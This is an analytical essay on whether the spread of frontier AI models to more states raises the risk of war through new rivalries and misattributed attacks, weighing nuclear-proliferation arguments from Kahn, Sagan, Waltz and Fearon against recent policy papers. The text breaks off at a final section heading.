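# Does the spread of powerful AI to more states raise the risk of war through new rivalries and misattributed attacks?

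## The question and the terms it needs

Governments use advanced artificial intelligence (AI) in hacking, weapons research, intelligence work and military planning, and more of them are gaining access to the most capable systems. The question is whether this spread makes war more likely. Scholars of war argued over much the same question when nuclear weapons spread. In a simple hypothetical case, states A and B are in a crisis, with troops on their common border, and state C has recently obtained an AI model that can break into the computers that run power grids. Half of A then loses power. At first, A's engineers cannot tell whether a fault or an intruder caused the outage or, if there was an intruder, whether it was sent by B, C or no government. A's leaders have to decide that night how to respond.

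Milder versions of this already occur. On the evening of 26 November 2026, the power failed in Israeli towns from the Haifa area to Beersheba. According to IsraelInfo's *Блэкаут в Израиле*, a Russian-language news report, the utility blamed a short circuit in the line to one generating unit. Automatic systems then cut off some customers for about 20 minutes to save the rest of the grid. No official mentioned hackers, but seventeen days earlier residents of north Tel Aviv had found leaflets in their letterboxes in which an Iranian hacking group, Handala, threatened Israel's energy sector if Israel struck Iran's. According to Skinner (2026), in *What a doomsday cyberattack could look like*, a daylong Microsoft outage, a nationwide halt to flights and failures at banks in the United States that month added to fears of a major attack, although officials had found no evidence of a common cause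 or of malice.

### Terms

*Diffusion* is the spread of a capability from its first holders to other states, which may build, buy, copy or steal it. The spread of military drones is a recent example. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) describes how the war in Ukraine led China, Russia, Iran and North Korea to share battlefield lessons, drone manufacturing and component supplies on a scale not seen before the war.

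Powerful AI here means a *frontier-class model*, an AI model whose abilities are close to those of the best models in existence at the time. Some developers keep such models on their own servers and sell access. Others release *open-weight models*, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the developer seeing how they are used. A *holder* is a state that can use a frontier-class model for military or intelligence purposes. A state whose intelligence service runs such a model on its own machines is a holder, but one whose foreign ministry only subscribes to an American company's chatbot is not, because the company can refuse its requests or close the account. A state does not become a holder just because developers are based there. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, a paper from the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory,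 complained that the United States had little ability to use the most powerful models for many of its most consequential defence needs, mostly because it lacked computing infrastructure and quick procurement.

Most research on war counts conflict by the *dyad*, a pair of states such as India and Pakistan. Among *n* states with powerful AI there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 dyads, so three states make three pairs and ten make forty-five. But Kempkey and colleagues cite research on enduring rivalries in which roughly 5 per cent of dyads account for a disproportionate share of international conflict and war. Most of the forty-five pairs would have nothing to fight about, and adding one state with a hostile neighbour could raise the risk of war more than adding five states without one.

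A *new dyad* is a pair of states in which one or both become able to do serious harm to the other because a capability has spread. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, gives an old example. The marine chronometer, a clock for commercial navigation, let ships fix their longitude, and nations that had been safe from European navies soon became vulnerable to them. The harm ran in only one direction. Iran and Britain may be a modern case. *Iranian hackers shut UK power plant for four days in unprecedented cyberattack* (ynet Global, 2026) relays a report in The Telegraph that Iran-linked hackers stopped a small British plant. Officials saw no threat to the wider grid, so the incident shows an attack across a great distance but not serious harm.

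*Escalation* is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side regards as significant. The Korean War escalated in scope when a civil conflict drew in American and Chinese forces. Only one side needs to regard the rise as significant, because two governments can see the same step differently. Generous and colleagues ask how escalatory an attack on a rival's AI infrastructure would be, and find it unclear where states would draw their red lines. A state might disable a rival's data centre as a warning, but the rival might see the attack as the start of a war.

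*Attribution* is the judgement of who carried out an attack and on whose orders, including how confident that judgement is. An attack on Poland's energy sector on 29 December 2025 shows why the definition has several parts. The targets included a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. The Hacker News (2026) reported that CERT Polska, Poland's computer emergency team, blamed Static Tundra, a group that researchers link to a unit of the FSB, Russia's security service. The security company ESET (2026) blamed Sandworm, another Russian group, with medium confidence, because the malware and methods overlapped strongly with that group's earlier work. A government could hold Russia responsible despite this disagreement, but would need to resolve it to punish the right unit. In August, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) disclosed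 that the campaign had also targeted a second heat and power plant, and called the attack considerably more complex than initially believed.

*Misattribution* is blaming an attack on an actor who did not carry it out. In the opening case, A would misattribute the attack if it blamed B for C's work. Blaming B for a short circuit would be the same mistake, though with no attacker at all. That mistake is easy to make. After an Israeli outage in October 2020, there was talk of a hack until the national cyber authority confirmed that nobody had attacked. A *false flag* is an operation designed to look like someone else's work. On 31 August 1939, German SS men posing as Polish saboteurs seized a radio station at Gleiwitz, which gave Hitler one of his pretexts for invading Poland the next day. A false flag succeeds only if it causes misattribution, which can also happen without any attempt to deceive.

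### Two routes to war

Diffusion could lead to war through open rivalry or mistaken blame. In the first case, a state that has newly acquired powerful AI and its opponent fight knowingly. For example, C might use its new means of hurting B to press an old territorial claim, or B might attack C before C can put the model to use. In the second, a state goes to war over an attack that it blames on the wrong party, as A might after its blackout. Strategists call such a war catalytic when a third party sets it off between two others, deliberately or not.

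These routes need different evidence. For open rivalry, the useful evidence is whether pairs of states fought more than comparable pairs after one or both acquired some earlier capability, especially nuclear weapons. For mistaken blame, it is how often and how fast investigators find the right culprit, and what governments do in the meantime. A low risk from one route would not imply a low risk from the other. Perfect forensics would not stop a war between open rivals, and a finding that new nuclear powers behave cautiously towards known rivals would reveal little about how a government responds to an anonymous attack.

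A war between minor holders can also grow. Kempkey and colleagues, whose subject is how smaller wars could pull in the great powers, break the process into a product:

risk = rate of smaller wars × great-power involvement × escalation × (1 − de-escalation)

Each factor after the first is the probability of one step, given that the previous step has happened. These steps are that great powers take opposite sides in a local war, their involvement creates pressure to escalate, and efforts to calm the crisis succeed or fail. One present-day example is Second Thomas Shoal in the South China Sea, where a clash between Chinese and Philippine vessels could trigger the American defence treaty with the Philippines.

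Kempkey and colleagues acknowledge that the Cold War is a difficult case for this model, because it produced dozens of proxy wars but no direct war between the superpowers. They argue that direct war was avoided because a high risk was managed successfully. Leaders had hours to make decisions in a crisis, the two sides had channels for talking, patrons could hold back their proxies, and each side recognised the other's nuclear red lines. They say AI could weaken all of these safeguards, but could also improve early warning. Their evidence for high risk is mixed. Great powers' commitments to defend allies failed to prevent escalation by the adversary in 41.4 per cent of 58 cases, which is directly relevant. The 1,152 moderately serious false alarms in American early-warning systems between 1977 and 1984 are much less relevant, because they concern the danger of accidental nuclear war rather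 than the effects of proxy wars. The absence of a direct superpower war is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks. If there had been forty independent proxy wars, each with the same chance of becoming a superpower war, a chance of about 7 per cent would still be compatible, at the usual 95 per cent level, with none of them doing so.

Misattribution would lead to war through a separate series of steps. An attack or a breakdown must coincide with a crisis, the victim must blame the wrong state and retaliate before discovering the error, and the retaliation must grow into war. If more states had powerful AI, the first step would probably be more likely, and the victim would probably have more suspects to consider at the second. The later steps depend more on governments than on AI.

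### What a frontier-class model adds to a state's means

Pruet and colleagues interviewed senior figures in American national security for their OpenAI paper, published in February 2026. They sort AI's effects on relations between states into three channels: force and deterrence, the resources behind national power, and a state's ability to understand its rivals. They decline to predict dates, and none of their interviewees felt able to predict the outcome. OpenAI sells the kind of model the paper is about. Jason Pruet also co-wrote the Los Alamos paper, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it would be if they had no author in common.

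Cyber operations and biology belong mainly to the channel of force and deterrence. A shortage of skilled people, material and time has kept most states from mounting sophisticated attacks, and Generous and colleagues expect AI to reduce the need for all three. The reduction is largest in cyber operations, because so much of the work is thinking and typing. Pruet and colleagues treat cyber operations as the prime example of "spiky" AI, which is extraordinary in a narrow area and ordinary elsewhere. In biology, a model can supply expertise, but the physical work remains. Kempkey and colleagues see the same limit in terrorism, where AI helps more with planning an attack than with carrying it out.

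Pruet and colleagues give at least as much weight to AI's slower effects through science. They imagine that by 2030 AI speeds up research on detecting submarines tenfold. Ten years later, the field would have made a century's worth of progress at the old pace, before the last of twelve planned American missile submarines had made its first deployment. Three NATO countries and Russia rely on such submarines staying hidden so that they can retaliate even after a first strike on their home country. The tenfold figure is an illustration, not an estimate, but it shows how research could outpace arms programmes, which plan for decades.

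On resources, Pruet and colleagues focus mainly on computing power, and whether an advantage in it becomes an advantage in everything else. When they wrote, only a few countries made frontier models, with many groups not far behind. They consider two nations, one ahead in AI and the other permanently behind, where the laggard can wait or try to cripple the leader's programme. If AI improves gradually with added resources, the laggard loses by attacking and can tolerate waiting. If ability jumps at some threshold and the jump brings decisive advantage, waiting may be worse for the laggard than a war, and a preventive attack becomes attractive. Believing that such a jump is coming is enough to make an attack attractive, while a government that thinks it has time to respond is less likely to strike, whatever the technology later turns out to do.

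Gains in intelligence and planning are the least visible. Pruet and colleagues distinguish social secrets, such as what a cabinet said about its war plans, from technological secrets, such as a method of breaking codes. A model might infer the cabinet's discussion from patterns in public behaviour, and might rediscover the method by reasoning alone. In planning, they point to moves that look good at first and turn out badly only several decisions later. Once one side's planners can see further ahead than that and the other side's cannot, they can set traps that their opponents cannot avoid. This advantage would arrive abruptly, and a rival would have trouble measuring it from outside because the work can be done in a small data centre. Better knowledge of a rival can calm fears that would otherwise lead to a first strike, or it can persuade a government that it would win.

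Pruet and colleagues list misattribution, misperception and instability in crises among the possible results in this channel. Generous and colleagues go further and name the loss of confident attribution as one of four ways deterrence could fail. A state that launched a nuclear missile could expect satellites and nuclear forensics to identify it. Generous and colleagues suggest that AI could produce weapons that are very hard to trace, including sophisticated cyberattacks and slow-acting biological agents, and that AI-made disinformation could help hide the attacker's identity. They cite no case in which this has happened.

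### Three positions

Pessimists think that war becomes more likely as more states acquire a powerful capability. Optimists think it need not, because states that can badly hurt each other have reason to be careful. Adherents of the transition view think the danger comes more from the period when power is shifting and hard to judge than from the final number of states with the capability.

How far the capability spreads matters to all these views. If only two or three states have frontier-class models, few new dyads, or pairs of states, appear, and the pessimists have little to fear. Kempkey and colleagues make every pathway in their study conditional on diffusion and do not try to forecast when it will come. Pessimists and optimists disagree about whether the states in new dyads fight more than they did before, while adherents of the transition view would ask whether the fighting happens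 early in a dyad's life or throughout it.

They also disagree about whether investigators can identify attackers. If investigators cannot, the optimists' argument is weakened most, because a threat of retaliation does not deter an attacker who expects to stay hidden. The last disagreement is over whether wrong or late blame leads to war. A government that accuses the wrong state may only expel its diplomats, and one that insists on a full account before acting may wait until the following summer, as the Polish public did.

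## The case that more holders mean more wars

Pessimists can start by counting the pairs of holders that could fight each other. Two holders form 1 pair, five form 10, and nine (the present number of nuclear-armed states) form 36. Opportunities for outside interference grow faster. Any holder could provoke a clash between any two others, which gives *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/2 combinations: none with two holders, 30 with five, and 252 with nine.

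These counts cover only clashes in which every party is a holder. A holder can also hurt a state that has no such model, and when those pairs are included, the total grows by a smaller proportion with each new holder. Among the 193 member states of the United Nations, 950 pairs include at least one holder if there are five holders, and 1,692 do if there are nine, so the total rises roughly in proportion to the number of holders.

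Most of these pairs have no quarrel. Diehl and Goertz, in *War and Peace in International Rivalry*, identified 1,166 rivalries between pairs of states since 1816 and classed 63 of them, or 5.4 per cent, as enduring. Kempkey and colleagues probably took their figure of 5 per cent for dyads in general from this work. If so, it is a share of the pairs that were already rivals. The UN's members form 18,528 pairs, and 63 would be about a third of 1 per cent of them. Yet Goertz and Diehl found in a related article that more than half of the wars between states since 1816 took place within enduring rivalries. At the extreme, such rivals were almost eight times as likely to go to war as a pair with one isolated conflict. Part of that gap follows from the definition, because a rivalry counts as enduring only after repeated clashes.

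The danger therefore depends more on who the holders are than on how many there are. Pessimists can fairly reply that states seek powerful weapons because they have enemies. The publisher of Diehl and Goertz's book gives as examples the rivalries between the United States and the Soviet Union, India and Pakistan, and Israel and its Arab neighbours. Five of the nine nuclear-armed states are on that list. If AI spreads in the same way, the new pairs of holders will include far more old rivals than random pairs would. But AI may spread differently, because a bomb programme costs so much that few states start one without an enemy in mind, whereas any state with enough computers can download and run an open-weight model.

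In *Some Problems in the Near Future*, the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn (1962) listed ten dangers of a world with many nuclear states, several of them involving open violence. Mobilising and moving an army takes time, which gives quarrelling governments a chance to stop, and Kahn feared that nuclear weapons would remove this delay. Even a dispute over fishing rights might then begin with a nuclear warning shot. Governments might bluff each other to the edge of war, some might try to disarm a neighbour before the rest of the world could react, and fear of such attacks might tempt others to strike first. Governments might also neglect conventional forces, which would leave them with only weak or extreme responses, and constant fear might push their politics towards apathy, panic or despotism.

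Kahn also worried about control and deception. More organisations would handle the weapons, with uneven training and discipline, so mistakes and unauthorised use would become more likely. Private groups might obtain bombs. Arms control would become harder because small powers would have to give up weapons they already had, instead of just agreeing not to acquire them. A large power could fake a missile launch by a small one to justify disarming it. A third party could also start a war between two others anonymously. Kahn asked how a country would know whose submarine had fired the missiles that destroyed two of its cities. The scholar James Johnson has since linked this danger to AI.

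Some of these dangers fit AI better than they fitted nuclear weapons. Kahn worried that the price of a bomb might fall to $100,000, which never happened, but an open-weight model costs nothing to download. A faked launch would convince people only if the small state had missiles. Similarly, each new holder of AI becomes a believable suspect for attacks it did not make. The fishing dispute fits less well, because few cyberattacks could frighten a government the way a nuclear explosion would. Generous and colleagues nevertheless think, though they give no example, that AI-assisted actions below the level of open war could turn a minor crisis into a major war without going through the usual intermediate steps.

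Kahn guessed that the world might have thirty or forty years before the system reached its breaking point. Sixty-four years later, no nuclear war has happened. This counts against him less than it seems to, because the world of many nuclear states he described never arrived. He also thought that small wars and accidents would create pressure for reform, so even on his account the worst might be avoided.

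### Sagan's argument about organisations

The political scientist Scott Sagan argues that governments intend to be rational but depend on organisations that often are not. This is his answer to optimists who ask why any government would risk a war that could destroy it. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, a debate with the optimist Kenneth Waltz first published in 1995, he describes how large organisations follow routines, settle for the first acceptable option, protect their budgets and learn mainly from failure. Firm civilian control can correct these habits in armed forces, but many new and would-be nuclear states have military rulers or weak civilian ones.

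Sagan tests this idea against three requirements of stable nuclear deterrence. States must not launch preventive attacks while a rival is building its arsenal, both sides must be able to retaliate after a nuclear attack, and weapons must not be set off by accident or without authority. He looks first at the United States, where officers were professional and civilians were firmly in charge, reasoning that any problem there would probably be worse elsewhere.

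American officers favoured preventive war. In August 1953 General Nathan Twining, the head of the air force, urged his fellow chiefs to prepare for decisions that might involve general war, before the Soviet Union gained the ability to destroy the United States. President Eisenhower refused. In June 1954 he asked a group of officers what they would do with a victory that left everything from the Elbe to Vladivostok in ruins. Sagan argues that civilians with wider concerns overruled the military, and that some new nuclear states will have nobody to do so. He does not claim that the United States came close to attacking.

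Sagan (2001) applied the argument to India and Pakistan in *The Perils of Proliferation in South Asia*. In late 1986 General Krishnaswami Sundarji, India's army chief, began an exercise called Brasstacks near the Pakistani border, with about 250,000 troops and 1,500 tanks. Sagan argues that Sundarji hoped to provoke a Pakistani military response that would give India an excuse to destroy Pakistan's nuclear programme. The evidence comes from one of Sundarji's associates and from the memoirs of another general, who wrote that the prime minister did not know of the plan. Devin Hagerty, a scholar of the region, thinks Brasstacks was a normal exercise that Pakistan misread. On either reading, civilian leaders ended the crisis. The 1965 war comes closest to Sagan's prediction, because Pakistan's military-led government attacked in Kashmir before an expected Indian build-up. Neither country had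 nuclear weapons then, so the case is evidence about officers' preferences but not about whether a nuclear threat would have restrained them.

His evidence on secure second strikes is mostly about habits that made forces easy to find or destroy. China tested a bomb in 1964 but had no reliable second strike until the early 1980s, partly because its missile officers asked for more missiles and did little to hide the ones they had. In 1967 Egypt's dawn air patrols ended every day at 7:30, so Israel attacked at 7:45, when the aircraft were on the ground. Pakistani builders later gave away the site of secret missiles by laying roads with unusually wide curves, as Soviet builders had done.

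Sagan's argument about accidents draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems that are very complex and "tightly coupled", meaning one step follows another too quickly for anyone to intervene. During the Cuban missile crisis, a technician put a training tape into a live radar system, and operators reported that a missile was about to hit Tampa, Florida. Just before Pakistan's nuclear tests in 1998, intelligence officers warned the prime minister that Indian and Israeli aircraft were about to attack the test site. Sagan could not establish whether they were mistaken or had invented the threat to make sure the tests went ahead. He expects new nuclear states to have more accidents than the superpowers did, because they tend to have secret programmes, hostile neighbours, political unrest, less money for safety, and leaders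 who delegate the power to launch.

Some parts of this argument apply to AI better than others. Impatient officers could favour attacking a rival before it catches up, and Generous and colleagues suggest that a lead of a few months might be enough to prompt strikes on AI infrastructure. But bombing data centres would only slow the rival down, because an air force that can destroy a reactor cannot be sure of destroying every copy of a model.

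The requirement of a secure second strike has no direct counterpart for AI, because a model is not a retaliatory force. AI matters here mainly as a threat to other states' nuclear forces. Road curves and patrol timetables can reveal where those forces are, and both show up as patterns in images and signals. If more states had powerful AI, more of them could search for these patterns.

Sagan's argument about accidents applies best to AI. Hackers work inside foreign networks that they only partly understand, and automated tools can act before a person can stop them. Distance gives states no extra warning of a cyberattack, so in this respect every pair of holders resembles neighbours such as India and Pakistan. Secrecy weakens supervision, as Sagan thought it did in covert nuclear programmes, and several agencies and contractors may run copies of the same model. But a stray intrusion usually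 does far less harm than an accidental nuclear explosion, so Sagan's argument is a better reason to expect more incidents than to expect more wars.

### How smaller wars could draw in great powers

An incident between two minor holders would matter much more if it drew in a great power. Kempkey and colleagues, writing in August 2026, describe two ways in which this could happen. In their model of direct escalation, whose formula appears in the previous section, a particular war grows step by step. In their model of strategic deterioration, smaller wars poison relations between great powers, which may then clash over something else:

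risk = instability effect × baseline rate of great-power crises × chance that a crisis becomes war

The instability effect multiplies the baseline risk of war between great powers, and a value of 1 means that smaller wars make no difference to that risk. In an invented example, great powers have a crisis every two years and 1 per cent of crises end in war. The baseline risk is then 0.5 per cent a year, and an instability effect of 1.2 would raise it to 0.6 per cent.

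| Factor | Meaning | Historical figure offered | Judgement as AI advances |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Direct escalation** | | | |
| Rate of smaller wars | Frequency of wars that could plausibly attract great powers | 61 active conflicts involving a state in 2024, the most since 1946 | Somewhat likely to rise |
| Great-power involvement | Chance that great powers support opposite sides | Alliances took effect in 23–30% of cases counting all treaty obligations, about 75% counting specific military commitments | Likely to rise |
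| Escalation | Chance that this support leads to direct confrontation | Commitments to allies failed to deter in 41.4% of 58 cases | Likely to rise |
| Failure of de-escalation | Chance that diplomacy and restraint do not contain it | None | Somewhat likely to rise |
| **Strategic deterioration** | | | |
| Instability effect | Multiplier on the existing risk | None | Likely to rise through politics, somewhat likely through weapons |
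| Baseline crisis rate | Great-power crises without the effect of smaller wars | 512 international crises of all kinds, 1918–2021 | No judgement |
| Crisis becoming war | Chance that a great-power crisis ends in armed conflict | 1,152 serious false alarms in American warning systems | No judgement |

The four factors in direct escalation are multiplied together, so small increases compound. If each rose by a tenth, the risk would rise by 46 per cent. But if better early warning and communication halved the failures of de-escalation while the other three factors each rose by a tenth, the risk would fall by a third. The factors may also be linked. Kempkey and colleagues point out that states use proxies partly to avoid fighting each other, so greater involvement could come with a lower chance of escalation. Russia's use of proxies in eastern Ukraine from 2014 stayed below the level of a great-power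 war, and the conflict escalated sharply when Russia invaded openly in 2022.

Besides the South China Sea, Kempkey and colleagues see possible direct escalation in Sudan and in the rivalry between India and Pakistan, which fought again in 2025. At least six foreign states support sides in Sudan's civil war, and a planned Russian naval base there would bring Russian and American ships close together. Kempkey and colleagues say that India and Pakistan now have opposing great-power patrons for the first time. This is doubtful, because in the war of 1971 the Soviet Union backed India, while the United States and China backed Pakistan. The United States sent an aircraft carrier to the Bay of Bengal, but China had privately told Pakistan that it would not intervene, and Indian intelligence had obtained the message before the war. The war ended without a clash between the patrons.

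Their examples of strategic deterioration are three military governments in the Sahel that expelled French forces and turned to Russia, and Armenia, which turned to the West after Russia failed to protect its interests in 2023. Their main example of a testing ground for weapons is the war in Ukraine, where one Ukrainian system uses machine vision to flag about 12,000 Russian targets a week. North Korea has agreed to send up to 12,000 workers to a Russian drone factory, and China supplies an estimated 80 per cent of the critical electronics in Russian drones.

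Kempkey and colleagues are almost certain that proxy wars speed up the development and spread of military AI. They are much less sure that this makes a great-power war more likely, because cheap drones in Ukraine seem to have helped defenders, competition in AI may not be a true arms race, and arms races do not reliably lead to war. They rate proxy wars as "somewhat likely" to increase the risk overall, and add that the increase may be small. All these ratings express how confident they are that a factor will rise, not how much it will rise. They say their wording follows the numerical scale used by British intelligence, but "somewhat likely" is not a term on that scale, so it is unclear what probability the rating represents.

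### The Cold War record

The main objection is the Cold War record of many proxy wars and no superpower war, which Kempkey and colleagues attribute to successful management of a high risk. The record alone cannot confirm this, because it also fits mediocre management of a small risk. Forty proxy wars without a superpower war would be consistent with a chance as high as about 7 per cent per war. In the direct-escalation model, this figure is the chance of escalation multiplied by the chance that de-escalation fails. If 41.4 per cent of proxy wars escalated, de-escalation must have worked at least 83 per cent of the time. If only 10 per cent escalated, a success rate of 28 per cent would have been enough.

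To tell these apart, we need evidence of the pressure itself, and much of what Kempkey and colleagues cite is evidence of something else. The unsafe missile procedures, like the false alarms, bear on accidental nuclear war. The 41.4 per cent figure measures failures to protect an ally, which come before any fight between great powers. The alert of American nuclear forces during the Arab-Israeli war of 1973 is more relevant. So is the Korean War, in which Soviet pilots secretly fought American ones and both governments kept quiet about it. The superpowers' forces were already shooting at each other, and restraint still prevented a wider war.

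Korea also casts doubt on the count of zero great-power wars. Chinese and American armies fought each other there for more than two years. Kempkey and colleagues treat China as a great power today, and the Correlates of War project, a standard source of data on wars, classes it as a major power from 1950. If China counts, at least one smaller war during the Cold War grew into a great-power war. One in forty proxy wars would be a rate of 2.5 per cent, which is low for any single war but worrying if there are many.

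Historians could test one version of the reply. If the safeguards that Kempkey and colleagues credit, such as communication channels and recognised red lines, kept the peace, crises should have escalated further without them. The Korean War fits this prediction, since it came before the 1963 hotline and before the superpowers had learned much about each other's limits. But serious crises were few, and the size of nuclear arsenals changed over the same years, so the effect of any one safeguard is hard to isolate. Until someone makes that comparison across many crises, the reply is a plausible interpretation of the record, not independent support for the pessimists.

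Sagan's chapter in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* draws a similar lesson, comparing the superpowers' experience to a walk across thin ice that they happened to survive once. Optimists have a simpler explanation, that each superpower held back because it knew the other could destroy it.

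## The case that more holders need not mean more wars

In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981), Kenneth Waltz turned this explanation into an argument for letting nuclear weapons spread slowly. He begins by arguing that governments risk war most readily when they expect to win or think that even defeat would be bearable. Britain and France blundered into the Crimean War in the 1850s with little information because they expected an easy victory. Japan attacked the United States in 1941 hoping for a series of possible but unlikely events. Nobody could prove such hopes wrong in advance, because too many things affect the course of a conventional war.

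The damage from fighting a nuclear-armed enemy is much easier to predict. Each warhead the enemy can deliver puts at least one city at risk, and whether the enemy can hit two cities or ten hardly affects the decision to fight. Waltz also expects nuclear weapons to remove some reasons for fighting. A state that can punish any invader does not need a neighbour's land as a buffer. It usually cares more about keeping its own territory than an invader does about taking it, so the invader has reason to believe its threats to retaliate.

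Waltz also argues that a small nuclear force is enough to deter an attack, because an attacker has to be sure of destroying all of it. During the Cuban missile crisis, American air commanders promised to destroy 90 per cent of the Soviet missiles on the island but would not guarantee the rest. A poor state could deploy ten real warheads and ten dummies and let its neighbours think it had more. Waltz asks whether Libya would attack Israel's nuclear weapons if two surviving bombs might fall on Tripoli and Benghazi. He thinks even a low probability of such retaliation would deter an attack.

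Waltz expected weak nuclear states to be more careful than strong ones. People who thought new nuclear states would be reckless often cited Idi Amin of Uganda and Muammar Gaddafi of Libya, but Waltz argued that both rulers became cautious when punishment might have cost them power. Amin stopped goading Britain once it seemed possible that Britain would send troops, and Gaddafi did not let the 1977 clashes with Egypt escalate.

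Kenneth Waltz thought the gradual spread of nuclear weapons was better than no spread, since some countries would otherwise face ruinous arms races and conventional wars. He also thought it was better than rapid spread, because states need time to learn what they can and cannot do with the weapons. He counted seven nuclear states in 1981. There are nine today, so the weapons have spread about as slowly as he wished.

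*Kenneth Waltz* (2009), a post on the blog Arms Control Wonk, describes the debate between Waltz and Sagan as an unfair fight, because Sagan has to be right only once and Waltz every time. Suppose that ten hostile pairs of nuclear states each have a 99.9 per cent chance of getting through a year without nuclear war. Over fifty years, the chance of at least one such war would be about 39 per cent. But this calculation leaves out the conventional wars that fear of the bomb might prevent over that period. Scholars have since used data on pairs of states to test whether it does prevent them. Waltz also expected that a few nuclear explosions would sober everyone involved and end the fighting quickly. This remains untested because no state has used a nuclear weapon since a second state acquired one.

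### Which premises belong to the bomb

Waltz's conclusion depends heavily on physical facts about nuclear weapons. One warhead can wreck a city, no defence reliably stops it, and every government knows this. The damage from a cyberattack is much harder to predict. An attack on a power grid might cause a blackout of an hour or a month, or fail completely. A government weighing such a risk is more like Britain and France before the Crimean War than the superpowers in 1962.

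Old nuclear weapons also stay useful when better ones appear. Waltz takes this point from the strategist Bernard Brodie, who applied it to any weapon that does not have to fight its own kind. The British battleship *Dreadnought* made older battleships obsolete in 1906, but a new American missile does not reduce the destructive power of an old Russian one. AI-assisted hacking is more like the battleship, because a defender with a better model may find and fix the flaw that an attack depends on. The two sides' relative strength then matters again, and a small, old force may not deter anyone.

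AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) contrasts nuclear weapons with AI. China deters the United States with about 600 warheads, 16 per cent of the American total of 3,700, but leaders would not tolerate having only 16 per cent of a rival's ability in AI. They also have no good way to measure that ability. Analysts can count warheads and ships, but they disagree even about how to test an AI model, and test scores do not show how it would perform in war.

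Waltz thought that unstable governments would seldom build nuclear weapons, because a bomb programme needs years of steady administration before it produces anything. An open-weight model does not require that of the governments that use it. Waltz also welcomed the spread of the bomb only if it was slow enough for governments to learn caution, and no one can assume that AI will spread that slowly.

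Waltz's more general premises apply to AI with little change. Rulers want to survive, and they take fewer risks when they expect to suffer for them. If AI gave a state the means to kill on a nuclear scale, for example with an engineered disease, his reasoning would apply to its relations with open rivals. He also considered anonymous nuclear attack but dismissed it because the attacker could not be sure of staying anonymous.

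Waltz also imagined a nuclear-armed Libya suffering retaliation for someone else's anonymous attack. The country that had been attacked, not knowing who was responsible, might claim that its intelligence services had identified Libya and take the opportunity to strike. Waltz used the example to show why Libya would have to be careful, even in its rhetoric. But it also shows how wrong blame could cause a war even if Libya were careful.

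### Fearon on AI and the nuclear balance

If advanced AI could disarm a nuclear state, optimists would lose their best evidence. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that it probably cannot. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. Fearon uses the term for anything from current models to systems far beyond human ability, so that his argument does not depend on how far the technology advances.

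His main example is North Korea, which has less than half of South Korea's population and 2 per cent of China's. Before 1945, such a state without a strong ally would have been nearly helpless against a determined great power. Its nuclear weapons now make an invasion extremely dangerous, however rich or well armed the invader is. To change this, AI would have to enable either a first strike that destroyed all of an enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against those that survived.

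Such a first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at about the same time. Fearon points out that this involves thousands of uncertain steps. If there were 1,000 independent steps, each 99.9 per cent likely to succeed, the chance of all of them succeeding would be about 37 per cent. Even at 99.99 per cent per step, there would be about a one in ten chance that at least one failed. An attacker could improve these odds by assigning several weapons to each target, though decoys could lower them.

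The attacker also could not rehearse the operation. An AI system that manages air traffic can learn from millions of flights, but a disarming strike happens once, against an enemy who has never faced one. Simulations would rest on assumptions that nobody could check. Even if a model correctly predicted success, its owners would have trouble knowing it was right. This is Fearon's strongest point, because it does not depend on any limit to the model's intelligence.

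Randomisation also limits what AI can predict. If a general chooses a route by tossing a coin in private, no amount of intelligence reveals the result until the order goes out. Missiles can also vary their flight paths unpredictably. A state that no longer trusted its missiles could deliver bombs by other means, such as smuggling them into enemy cities along drug-trafficking routes. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because of American missile defences. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, they could hide in Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, a suggestion Fearon credits to Andrew Lim.

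Fearon also expects cyberattacks on command systems to have only temporary effects, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. To guard against such attacks, nuclear states can isolate their systems more strictly from outside networks and use printed random codes. Fearon makes an exception for an AI that could control the minds of generals, but doubts that nuclear war would then be among the world's five most serious problems.

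All this applies to states that have arranged their forces well. Sagan's evidence that armed forces often leave their weapons exposed therefore seriously qualifies the argument, as does the time that countermeasures take. Fearon accepts that AI could improve the odds that a first strike against existing forces succeeds, and that efforts to restore security could start a dangerous arms race. He thinks a planned surprise attack is unlikely and worries more about a severe crisis in which each side fears the other is about to strike.

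### Wider access and the return of the attribution problem

Fearon guesses that AGI's most worrying effects on national security will come from people outside governments. More individuals and small groups may learn to make biological, chemical or radiological weapons. He reasons that if anyone could design and release a deadly, highly infectious pathogen, more than one of the world's eight billion people would try. States have more reason to hold back, because they fear retaliation and would struggle to protect their own populations from infection. He also expects AI to spread distrust through propaganda, which would make it harder for societies to deal with such threats. Production and delivery at scale remain difficult, and states share an interest in keeping these weapons from terrorists. But monitoring would be hard, because the same research has great civilian benefits.

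He worries about, among others, "groups ambiguously connected with states", which bring back the problem that deterrence between governments seemed to avoid. Suppose a militia that has been paid for years by a neighbouring government releases a pathogen. Investigators may identify the militia but not learn whether the government ordered the attack or even knew of it. If the victim holds the government responsible for everything its clients do, it may punish a government that had no part in the attack. If the victim demands proof of an order, governments can use such groups with little fear of punishment.

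Karl Mueller, in the same volume, notes that nobody could bomb American AI facilities anonymously, while sabotage or a cyberattack might stay hidden. He adds that attacks small enough to hide may do limited damage. This argument is more reassuring about cyber operations than about an infectious disease, which can start small and spread.

Optimists have a partial answer to the problem of identifying an attacker when the attacker wants to coerce. To obtain a concession, the attacker must make clear what it wants, and the victim can infer from the demand which interests to threaten, even without proof of who attacked. This does not work against a group that simply wants to kill, or against a third party that makes no demand because it wants two others to fight.

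### Better defences

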